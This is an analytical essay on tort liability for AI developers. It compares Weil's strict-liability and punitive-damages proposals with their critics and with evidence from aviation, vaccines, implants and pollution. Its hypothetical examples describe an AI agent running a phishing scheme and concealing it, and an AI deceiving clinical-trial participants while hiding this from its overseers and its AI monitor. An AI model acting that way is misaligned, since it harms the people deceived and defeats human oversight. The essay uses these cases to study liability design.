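In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should be the main tool for governing AI, with other rules filling the gaps. Risky AI systems create an externality, as carbon emissions do. The textbook answer to climate change is a tax, since a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, by contrast, he argues that it is hard to say in advance how much risk a given decision adds, but easier to trace a harm afterwards to the system that caused it.

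*The Case for AI Liability* (2025) argues that a legislature must roughly agree on how dangerous AI is before it can write safety rules, and that experts are far from agreeing. Liability does not require such agreement, because a developer whose systems turn out to be harmless pays nothing. It also uses what developers know about their own systems, which regulators would struggle to learn.

Weil therefore favours strict liability, and he helped design a Rhode Island bill that would introduce a version of it. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and hides what it is doing. Under the bill, a victim would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer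 would then be liable.

Multiplying damages by 1/q does not work for the largest harms, because nobody could collect the damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. For these, q is close to zero because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working.

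He proposes to charge firms for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

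The size of the award needed depends on how often small failures come before large ones. An award of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every deployment this dangerous produces a case like the clinical trial, which would mean 500 such cases for each catastrophe. If only half of them did, the award would have to be $4 billion. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, but probably could not make developers guard against the worst risks if there were only 10.

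Developers might also learn to prevent only the small harms that serve as warning shots. A system that cheats clumsily in a clinical trial gets caught, while a more capable one might behave well until it had a chance to do something bigger. A developer that trained away the clumsy cheating would escape punitive damages without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

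This is sensible in principle, but it requires a jury to estimate a second quantity besides the chance of catastrophe. Weil thinks juries could manage with the help of expert witnesses, by choosing a figure within the range that a reasonable person might have reached. He also points out that regulators must guess at the same risks when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem. However, a regulator can base a useful rule, such as a required test, on a rough guess, whereas a jury has to award a specific sum. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the damages differ by a factor of 100.

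The proposal would also need changes in the law. Weil says that plaintiffs could seldom prove malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award punitive damages many times the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this, and in February 2026 he was still presenting liability as the central pillar of AI governance (Harvard College, 2026).

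### The argument for a smaller role

Weil's article was a response to one by Van der Merwe and his co-authors, who had given tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role a few months earlier. They see strengths in tort law because courts can judge new technology case by case without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and because companies would find it harder to capture courts in many states than one regulator. But they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

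One of their reasons is that a firm responds to its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer with the $120 million safeguard believes the danger is only a quarter of what it really is. It then expects the safeguard to save $75 million rather than $300 million, and skips it even if it is certain to pay for any harm. The companies most eager to release may also be the ones that underestimate the danger most. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. As Weil argues, liability works without agreement about the risk, but each developer then acts on its own estimate.

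In response, Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with larger policies for more dangerous models. A more cautious party would then have to agree to the risk, and a developer with neither an affordable policy nor enough capital of its own couldn't deploy. This answers the objection, but it requires permission before release, and Weil himself calls it a bit of a hybrid. On this point the two sides differ mainly over whether an insurer or an official should do the checking.

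They also disagree about how quickly liability can take effect. Tort law develops through decided cases, but most claims settle and the rest can take years. Weil replies that legislatures could set the rules in advance, and that developers respond to the damages they expect rather than to past awards. This is true, but his proposal then depends on legislation, just as regulation does. Until such legislation passes, American developers mostly face ordinary negligence law, which he considers inadequate.

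Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage AI development that does more good than harm. Weil answers that regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same reduction in risk, because some rules would be too strict and others too lax, while developers facing liability could look for the cheapest precautions. Weil's answer follows from the formula if q is near 1 and the developer judges the risk correctly. If neither is true, a crude rule could easily do better than liability.

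He accepts some of their objections. Nobody can sue over election interference the way an injured patient can. If a company publishes a model that helps competitors catch up, and this leads another developer to rush and cause harm, the victim could not sue the first company.

### Whether liability discourages looking for danger

A developer can lower q·p(x)·H by making harm less likely or by making it harder to prove. Ramakrishnan's main criticism of liability rests on the second possibility. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, the records may help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. So a purely self-interested company may prefer to test less thoroughly and say little about what it finds.

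Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive for decades. Ramakrishnan considers it more serious for AI because a few companies have so much of the expertise, and everyone else relies on them to discover the risks. Liability would then weaken the public's main source of information about the risks it is supposed to control.

The lawsuits against OpenAI show how liability can give a firm reasons both to avoid and to keep written safety records. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that the company released the model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. A cautious lawyer might conclude that such objections should not be in writing. But OpenAI also relies on records in its defence. It says the model passed thorough testing and points to a published safety scorecard.

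Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that the second effect can outweigh the first. They argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and they cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this. But their examples from nuclear power and aviation come from industries where regulators already demand detailed records, and a company that has to keep records anyway has a strong reason to keep good ones. The examples therefore offer more support for Ramakrishnan's view that regulation is needed to get developers to investigate than for leaving the matter to liability.

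Under strict liability, what the developer knew would no longer decide the case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung listed it as one possible fix in 2024, but Ramakrishnan now thinks it would be a partial fix at most. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more damaging to the developer, because causation would be nearly all that a plaintiff had to prove.

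His example is a developer choosing how to release a model that could help with cyberattacks. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company has logs, and a victim may be able to trace an attack to the model. If the company publishes the weights, misuse is more likely but much harder to trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the model on its servers carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm and q is 0.6, while publishing the weights carries a 2% chance of the same harm and q is 0.2. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $60 million if it keeps the model on its servers and only $40 million if it publishes the weights, even though publishing is riskier. Under negligence, it would at least have to worry that a jury would find the riskier choice careless.

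Multiplying damages by 1/q would remove this advantage, because the expected payments would become $100 million and $200 million. But a court would have to estimate how likely each kind of release was to leave evidence, and punish a developer more heavily when evidence was less likely. Judges wary of large punitive awards may be unwilling to do this.

Weil's 2024 response to van der Merwe and colleagues does not address the disclosure problem. His insurance requirement would help somewhat, since a developer that needs a policy has to show an insurer some evidence of safety. But the developer could still choose which tests to run and which results to hand over, unless the insurer insisted on running its own tests of the model.

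Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could make ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for not having hired those evaluators. These measures would help, but they take effect only after someone has been hurt and has won in court, so a developer that expects to avoid detection has little to fear from them. He concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before any harm occurs. In September 2024, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

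## What company liability did to safety and innovation in other industries

American courts widened companies' liability for their products in the 1960s and 1970s, and lawsuits then multiplied. Congress later reduced that liability in a few industries. Economists have used both changes to test whether companies respond to lawsuits as the deterrence formula predicts.

A company that expects to pay more in damages may make its product safer, sell less of it, or leave the business to other firms. All three reduce its legal bills, and people often confuse them when they ask whether liability works. If an aircraft maker closes its factory, for example, nobody will crash in the planes it would have built, but its customers may keep flying old planes that are more dangerous than the new ones would have been.

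### The "uneasy case"

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) questions whether letting consumers sue manufacturers is worth the cost when a product is widely sold. Customers and regulators already punish the makers of dangerous products. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Safety can also attract customers. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting them with parachutes. The benefit of liability is only the safety it adds beyond what these pressures already produce.

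Polinsky and Shavell found little sign that product liability had made products safer. They relied mainly on studies of three products: Andrew Craig and Robert Martin's work on small aircraft, John Graham's on cars, and Richard Manning's on the DPT childhood vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus.

| Product | Legal pressure | Safety | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
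| Small aircraft | Makers' spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before | The easiest improvements may have come first |
| Cars | Court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash, 1950–1988 | No detectable effect on deaths | The number of reported cases is a rough measure of legal pressure |
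| DPT vaccine | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same | Makers may have had no safer design to switch to |

The cost of the system was easier to see. Victims and companies together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims received. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that product liability was often not worth having for products such as cars and drugs, though they did not call for immediate changes to the law. They thought the case for liability was stronger for products sold in small numbers, which attract less attention from reporters and regulators. They also thought it was stronger for harm to people who are not customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they cannot punish a company by shopping elsewhere.

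Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that a few rough studies with weak results were a poor reason to abolish a body of law. They complained that Polinsky and Shavell had not examined markets or regulators in the same way. Markets can be slow to respond to defects. For instance, defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

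Goldberg and Zipursky also pointed out that planes and vaccines are unusual products. Much of what makes a plane fly also stops it from crashing, so its maker has good reason to get this right even without lawsuits. Lawsuits, news coverage and regulation also reinforce one another. A lawsuit may uncover a danger that reporters then write about and regulators then act on, so customers and regulators might do less if nobody could sue. Goldberg and Zipursky added that if liability and regulation did duplicate each other, this would be as good an argument for cutting regulation as for cutting liability.

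The two sides read some of the same evidence differently. Graham examined five vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and the introduction of airbags. He did not find liability necessary for any of the improvements, since other pressures would have produced them eventually. Polinsky and Shavell stressed this finding. Goldberg and Zipursky stressed that he considered liability a contributing factor in most cases, and that in some it seemed to bring the improvement sooner. If a safer fuel tank arrives a few years later, more people are burned in the meantime, and in an industry that replaces its products every few months, an improvement that arrives years late may be useless.

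Other evidence suggests that companies pay attention to lawsuits. In a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, executives at large firms said product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though they often could not tell what they should change in response. Polinsky and Shavell disregard such interviews because interviews do not measure accidents. The economist W. Kip Viscusi and a colleague, Joni Hersch, studied 29 product lawsuits and found that awards against companies, and even newspaper reports of pending suits, lowered the companies' share prices relative to those of similar firms (Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*).

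Goldberg and Zipursky make the stronger argument about abolition, because the studies are too crude to rule out a useful effect. But aircraft makers' legal costs rose ninefold with no visible improvement in safety, which counts against expecting large benefits from more liability in an industry that regulators already watch closely.

### Small aircraft after 1994

The aircraft industry also provides a test of reducing liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. About 70% of small aircraft had already reached that age. The law could not change how those planes had been built, but it could change how people flew and maintained them, because an owner who crashed could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

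In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) start from the fact that both the manufacturer and the owner can prevent accidents. If the manufacturer pays a share s of the loss L, the owner bears only (1 − s)·L and takes less care than if they bore all of L. This tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm is called moral hazard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash costs $1 million and the owner expects to recover 60% of it from the manufacturer. A $600 inspection that lowers the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $1,000 of expected loss, but the owner would bear only $400 of that loss, so the owner skips the inspection. Once the manufacturer no longer pays anything, the owner bears the full $1,000 and has the inspection done.

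Helland and Tabarrok studied accidents between 1982 and 2003 in a sample of 20,000 planes. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the law, adjusting for model, age, use and year. Losing the right to sue was associated with an 11% fall in the chance of an accident, and the fall was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after 1994. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, which makes it less likely that something else about 18-year-old planes explains the result. The final version of the study put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

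Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They flew much less at night and retired old planes sooner. In accidents that investigators blamed only on the weather, crews whose planes had lost coverage were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected in the past year.

The benefit may be smaller than it sounds. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that an 11% reduction in accidents would have meant about 58 fewer deaths in a year like 1993, assuming that fatal accidents fell as much as others. But when they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones clearly declined. Pilots already had a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, regardless of who was liable.

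The study also doesn't examine whether manufacturers became less careful with new planes after 1994, knowing that their liability would now eventually end. So it can't show whether liability makes products safer, but it does show that compensating the people who control a risk can lead them to take more of it.

### Fewer new planes and different makers

Liability may also have reduced safety by making new planes scarce. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. They estimated that pilots kept flying older planes as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. These estimates depend on how much of the fall in sales was due to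 liability, and the deep recession of the early 1980s probably reduced sales too.

Something similar may happen with other products that protect people. Viscusi describes a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared deaths from accidents other than car crashes in states that limited lawsuits and states that didn't. They estimated that the limits prevented about 24,000 deaths over two decades. They argued that liability raises the price of goods and services that make people safer, so people use fewer of them. But the estimate is hard to trust, because most accidental deaths have nothing to do with a defective product, and states that limit lawsuits may differ from the others in many ways.

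For a while, newer companies also took over the production of small planes. Cessna and Beech stopped making them because of liability, and Piper went bankrupt. All three had been building planes since before the Second World War, and until 1994 an accident in any plane they had ever made could lead to a lawsuit. A new company had no old planes in the air, so it did not face this risk, even if its new planes were no safer. After the law passed, Cessna and Beech resumed production and a reorganised Piper returned. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the law even though it took away their members' right to sue, presumably because they wanted companies to keep making planes.

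### When makers and suppliers withdrew

Vaccine makers had less room than aircraft makers to respond to liability by improving their product, because biology and federal approval rules limited the designs they could sell. By the mid-1980s, two of the three American makers of the DPT vaccine had withdrawn from the market, according to a 2011 Supreme Court decision. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1986, partly because it feared that lawsuits would make an important vaccine scarce or too expensive without making it safer, according to Goldberg and Zipursky.

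The scheme pays people injured by vaccines from a fund without requiring them to prove fault, and they generally have to apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. This structural rule replaces much of the manufacturers' liability. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. Because the tax is the same for every maker of a given vaccine, the scheme gives no maker a financial reward for selling a safer version than its rivals.

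Protection from lawsuits may have encouraged new vaccines. Amy Finkelstein found in a 2004 study that there were 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three federal policies that aimed to increase the use of existing ones. Only one of these policies, the 1986 scheme, reduced liability. The other two expanded demand directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reducing liability.

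The clearest evidence that liability can drive companies out of a market comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break apart and damage the surrounding bone, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling it to Vitek. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but defending them took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

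Liability law can change what a company does even if courts never find the company liable. The deterrence formula counts only damages, but damages were not what made jaw implants a bad business for DuPont. DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also withdrew after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers. Many of the remaining suppliers demanded strong promises of indemnification, along with proof that the implant maker had enough insurance or other assets to honor those promises.

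*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave a market instead of charging more. The model ignores production costs and assumes that implant makers buy 1 − p units of the material at price p, so none will pay more than 1. Each unit sold carries an expected legal cost of l for the supplier. The supplier's profit from implants is (p − l)·(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2, so a higher l raises the price and reduces sales. Once l reaches 1, the supplier can't make a profit at any price implant makers would pay, so it stops selling to them and keeps selling to its other customers.

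Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the makers of those had separate problems. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers, so the shortage of materials is a better explanation than a general loss of confidence in implants. Some firms may have moved their research to other devices, but Galasso and Luo calculate that this accounts for at most 17% of the effect.

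DuPont and the other suppliers did not produce noticeably fewer polymer patents, since implants had been a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later.

Patents are an imperfect guide to whether patients were better off. The study estimates the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but not how many failed implants patients avoided. Some of the missing devices might have been as bad as Vitek's.

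### Research in other industries

Most companies face less drastic liability than DuPont did, and moderate liability can give them a reason to invent safer products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers and found that liability costs raised the intensity of product research by 15% at the sample average. The effect turned negative at very high costs. Galasso and Luo found a similar benefit from moderate liability in their earlier study of malpractice law, where companies patented fewer medical devices after states made doctors harder to sue.

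The 15% figure is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs for their size, which he sees as a sign that courts dislike new technology. If so, companies that do more research would attract more lawsuits, which could produce the same correlation even if lawsuits did nothing to encourage research. In 2012 he acknowledged that the causes were hard to separate, and he took a more negative view of liability than the 15% figure might suggest.

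Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge new risks more harshly. In one experiment, state judges chose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug had a known 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the patient. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but its true risk could have been as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one. In discussion, they said that a company gets less blame for a well-known danger.

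In another of his experiments, mock jurors punished a company for weighing the costs and benefits of a safety improvement, even though it used the same method as the federal highway safety agency. The result supports Ramakrishnan's worry that a developer might prefer not to investigate its own risks.

More recent work by Galasso and Luo (2026) looks at products that reached the market. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combines records of lawsuits with records of new devices from leading medical device firms. Firms that had been sued introduced fewer new products, and so did competitors selling the same category of device. Galasso and Luo found no decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting, so the firms were still inventing.

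### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier developers face some of the conditions that made lawsuits a serious threat in these industries. When a small plane crashes, investigators usually know which model it was, and federal law requires an investigation of every civil aviation accident. The Hugging Face break-in was about as easy to trace, but many other AI harms are harder to trace, and no agency has a general duty to investigate them.

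Liability also needs repeated claims to improve safety, because a company learns how much a danger will cost by paying for it many times. Makers of small aircraft once faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year. Families have already brought a series of similar claims over chatbots and suicide, so developers may be learning how much to spend on preventing that kind of harm, but they can't learn this way about a catastrophe that happens only once.

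Aircraft makers also knew roughly what could go wrong, because they sold the same models for years and could study decades of accidents. A frontier developer may release a model with new abilities before anyone has finished working out what its previous model could do. If juries treat unfamiliar risks as harshly as Viscusi's experiments suggest, developers could expect to pay higher damages. But those damages would also be hard to predict, and a developer that cannot tell which precautions a jury will care about has less reason to pay for any particular one.

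Liability may be more useful for AI than these studies suggest, because the disappointing safety results come from industries with strong regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration approves vaccines. No American agency certifies frontier models in the same way, so liability has more room to improve safety.

Like Hugging Face, many potential victims of AI are strangers to the company that built it. Polinsky and Shavell thought liability was most justified in this situation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also argues that market pressure does less to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders than accidents that hurt customers. He adds that frontier developers' race for market share distorts their research spending, which leaves liability with more carelessness to correct but also stronger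 financial pressure to overcome.

The lesson about careless pilots applies mainly to deployers. A hospital that expects the developer to pay for every mistake may not back up its appointment records. A patient who misses an operation because those records were lost could not have prevented it, so compensating the patient carries little risk of encouraging the carelessness that Helland and Tabarrok found.

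An AI developer might still respond as DuPont did, because it also supplies one general-purpose product to many industries. Galasso and Luo suggest that this could easily happen in AI, because the harms are hard to predict and many businesses using AI are small enough to go bankrupt if sued. Plaintiffs would then have reason to sue the supplier instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $2 billion a year from a model, including $5 million from hospitals, and expects hospital use to cost it $20 million a year in claims and legal fees. It would stop selling to hospitals, and patients would avoid the model's harms but lose its benefits. The developer would still earn $1.995 billion a year from other customers, so it would have no new reason to delay releasing the model. It would also have little reason to slow work on the next one, just as DuPont's retreat from implants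 did not slow its research on polymers.

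## Firms that cannot pay, and ways to make the threat real

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, as happened with Vitek, the bankrupt maker of jaw implants. Victims go without compensation, and deterrence is weaker because a firm has less reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for.

### Why a bigger disaster adds no deterrence

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so they treat the accident as they would a $30,000 one. In the deterrence formula, once the harm H exceeds a firm's assets A, the firm's expected penalty is p·A instead of p·H, and further increases in H don't raise it.

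In this example, the developer has $3.5 billion in assets, and its victims always win in court. It could spend $120 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a harm from 4% to 1%.

| Size of the harm (invented numbers) | Expected harm the safeguard prevents | Expected damages the developer saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $105 million |
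| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $105 million |

The developer never buys the safeguard, although for the trillion-dollar harm it would be worth 250 times its price.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here. If courts treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, the developer expects to pay $140 million (4% of $3.5 billion) without it and nothing with it, so it buys the safeguard. With less than $3 billion in assets, it would skip the safeguard under either rule. Limited assets can also lead a firm to take on an activity it should avoid. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, just because the company could never lose more than its $100 million.

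The leading AI developers, which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, could pay for something like the Hugging Face break-in many times over, but they might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No developer could pay for a pandemic. Even the damage from a hurricane might be too much, because most of a developer's value comes from expected future profits, and investors would expect much lower profits after a catastrophe. The many small companies that build products on top of frontier models could go bankrupt over far less damage.

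### Moving the danger to a firm with nothing to lose

Companies can also choose how much they have to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two of its former employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the pesticide back to it. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32.

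Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a large company time to move hazardous work into a small one, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, while courts and legislatures were changing the liability rules. In risky sectors, these changes were associated with substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations appeared. A related study by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that where workers' exposure created legal risk, firms kept fewer stages of production in-house and small firms did more of the work.

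These are correlations, and large companies had other reasons to contract out work in the 1970s. Alberini and Austin tested the idea on toxic spills between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleanup costs rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison makes the rule look useless or harmful. Once they allowed for this, strict liability seemed to make spills less severe. They also found signs that riskier production had moved to small firms. But a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Existing small firms may have taken on the more dangerous work.

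The clearest evidence comes from a Supreme Court case about parent companies. Under the Superfund law, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. Before 1998, when a subsidiary could not pay, some federal courts made its parent company pay if the parent controlled it or had the power to. Other courts did so only in unusual cases such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that ordinary control of a subsidiary was not enough to make its parent liable. The ruling gave new protection to parents in regions where courts had been stricter, but hardly changed the law for parents elsewhere.

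Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using EPA records for 6,953 parent companies. The records let them compare plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They were also 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

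Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, so the threat of paying for cleanup had affected how carefully these plants worked but apparently not how much they produced. They suggest this is because the cost of controlling ground pollution often doesn't rise with output. If AI safety costs are similar, making a developer's parent company or investors liable could improve its precautions without delaying its releases.

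Legislators might also make a parent company liable without intending to. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a test of day-to-day authority that resembles one of the control tests the Supreme Court rejected for Superfund, so a company that trained its models in a thinly funded subsidiary might still have to pay.

An oil company can avoid paying to plug (seal) an old well, without using a subsidiary, by selling the well before plugging is due. Plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of well transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023, and found that wells that earn little are especially likely to be transferred, and to go to firms that earn little. Transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged, according to the Ford School of Public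 Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A well that is still producing does not need plugging yet, and NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* points out that a small firm with low costs may be able to keep a poor well profitable for longer. However, transferred wells went on to produce about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, so the prospect of more oil can't have been the sellers' only motive.

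### What happened when Texas required bonds

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to buy a bond or similar cover, so that someone else would pay if they abandoned their wells. Sellers set the price of this cover based on a producer's finances and safety record, according to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019).

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the law's effects by comparing firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not need them yet. This comparison was possible because producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not delay complying.

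| Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry | Rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002 |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving the industry | 7.0% in 2001 and 7.1% in 2002 |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned, per site they had run | Fell from about 0.08 to 0.025 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per site | Fell by about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active rig | Fell by about 69% |

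The fall in blowouts is the least certain result, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms and had to use statewide totals. With neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was smaller but still large, at 51%.

The bonds made small producers more careful and cut their output by about 5%. The small producers with the worst environmental records left the business. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better records. Some of the rest had come from expensive wells that may have done more harm than good.

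This is probably the best evidence that a government can restore deterrence where firms cannot pay. But the large producers, which could already pay for the damage they did, hardly changed their behaviour. A similar rule for AI might drive out reckless small companies without changing how the few leading developers behave, unless the required sum was enormous.

Bonds also fail when they are too small. The states in the study of well transfers require financial guarantees, but often for much less than it costs to plug the wells. Once a firm owes more than it has, officials may be afraid to enforce the rules, because bankrupting it would leave its wells and mines to taxpayers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes this reluctance, and how firms keep useless wells barely running to put off the cleanup. An AI regulator might be just as reluctant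 if shutting down a failing developer would leave nobody to secure its models.

Who has a reason to check on the firm depends on the kind of bond. A company that guarantees the bond will lose money if the driller walks away, so it looks at the driller's record first. If the driller deposits its own cash, no outsider gains a reason to watch it, but it has more of its own money at stake. (A developer could also forfeit a deposit for releasing a model unsafely, even if no harm followed, which would bear more directly on the race.)

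### Making developers buy insurance

Suppose the developer with $3.5 billion has to insure against the $10 billion harm. A fair premium equals the expected harm, which is $400 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place, the developer saves $300 million in premiums by spending $120 million, so it buys the safeguard.

If the insurer can't check whether a developer is careful, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves nothing by being careful, and skips the safeguard. This is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured developer would at least risk losing its own money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that in that case requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring insurance.

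But a minimum asset requirement can shut out firms that should be in the market. In an example from Shavell's earlier article, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less than that but would gladly pay the $100,000. For frontier AI, the minimum might have to be tens of billions of dollars, which would protect the largest developers from new competitors.

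Firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. A person with $30,000 in assets who insured against $100,000 in liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The people the public most needs to be insured are therefore the least likely to want insurance, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

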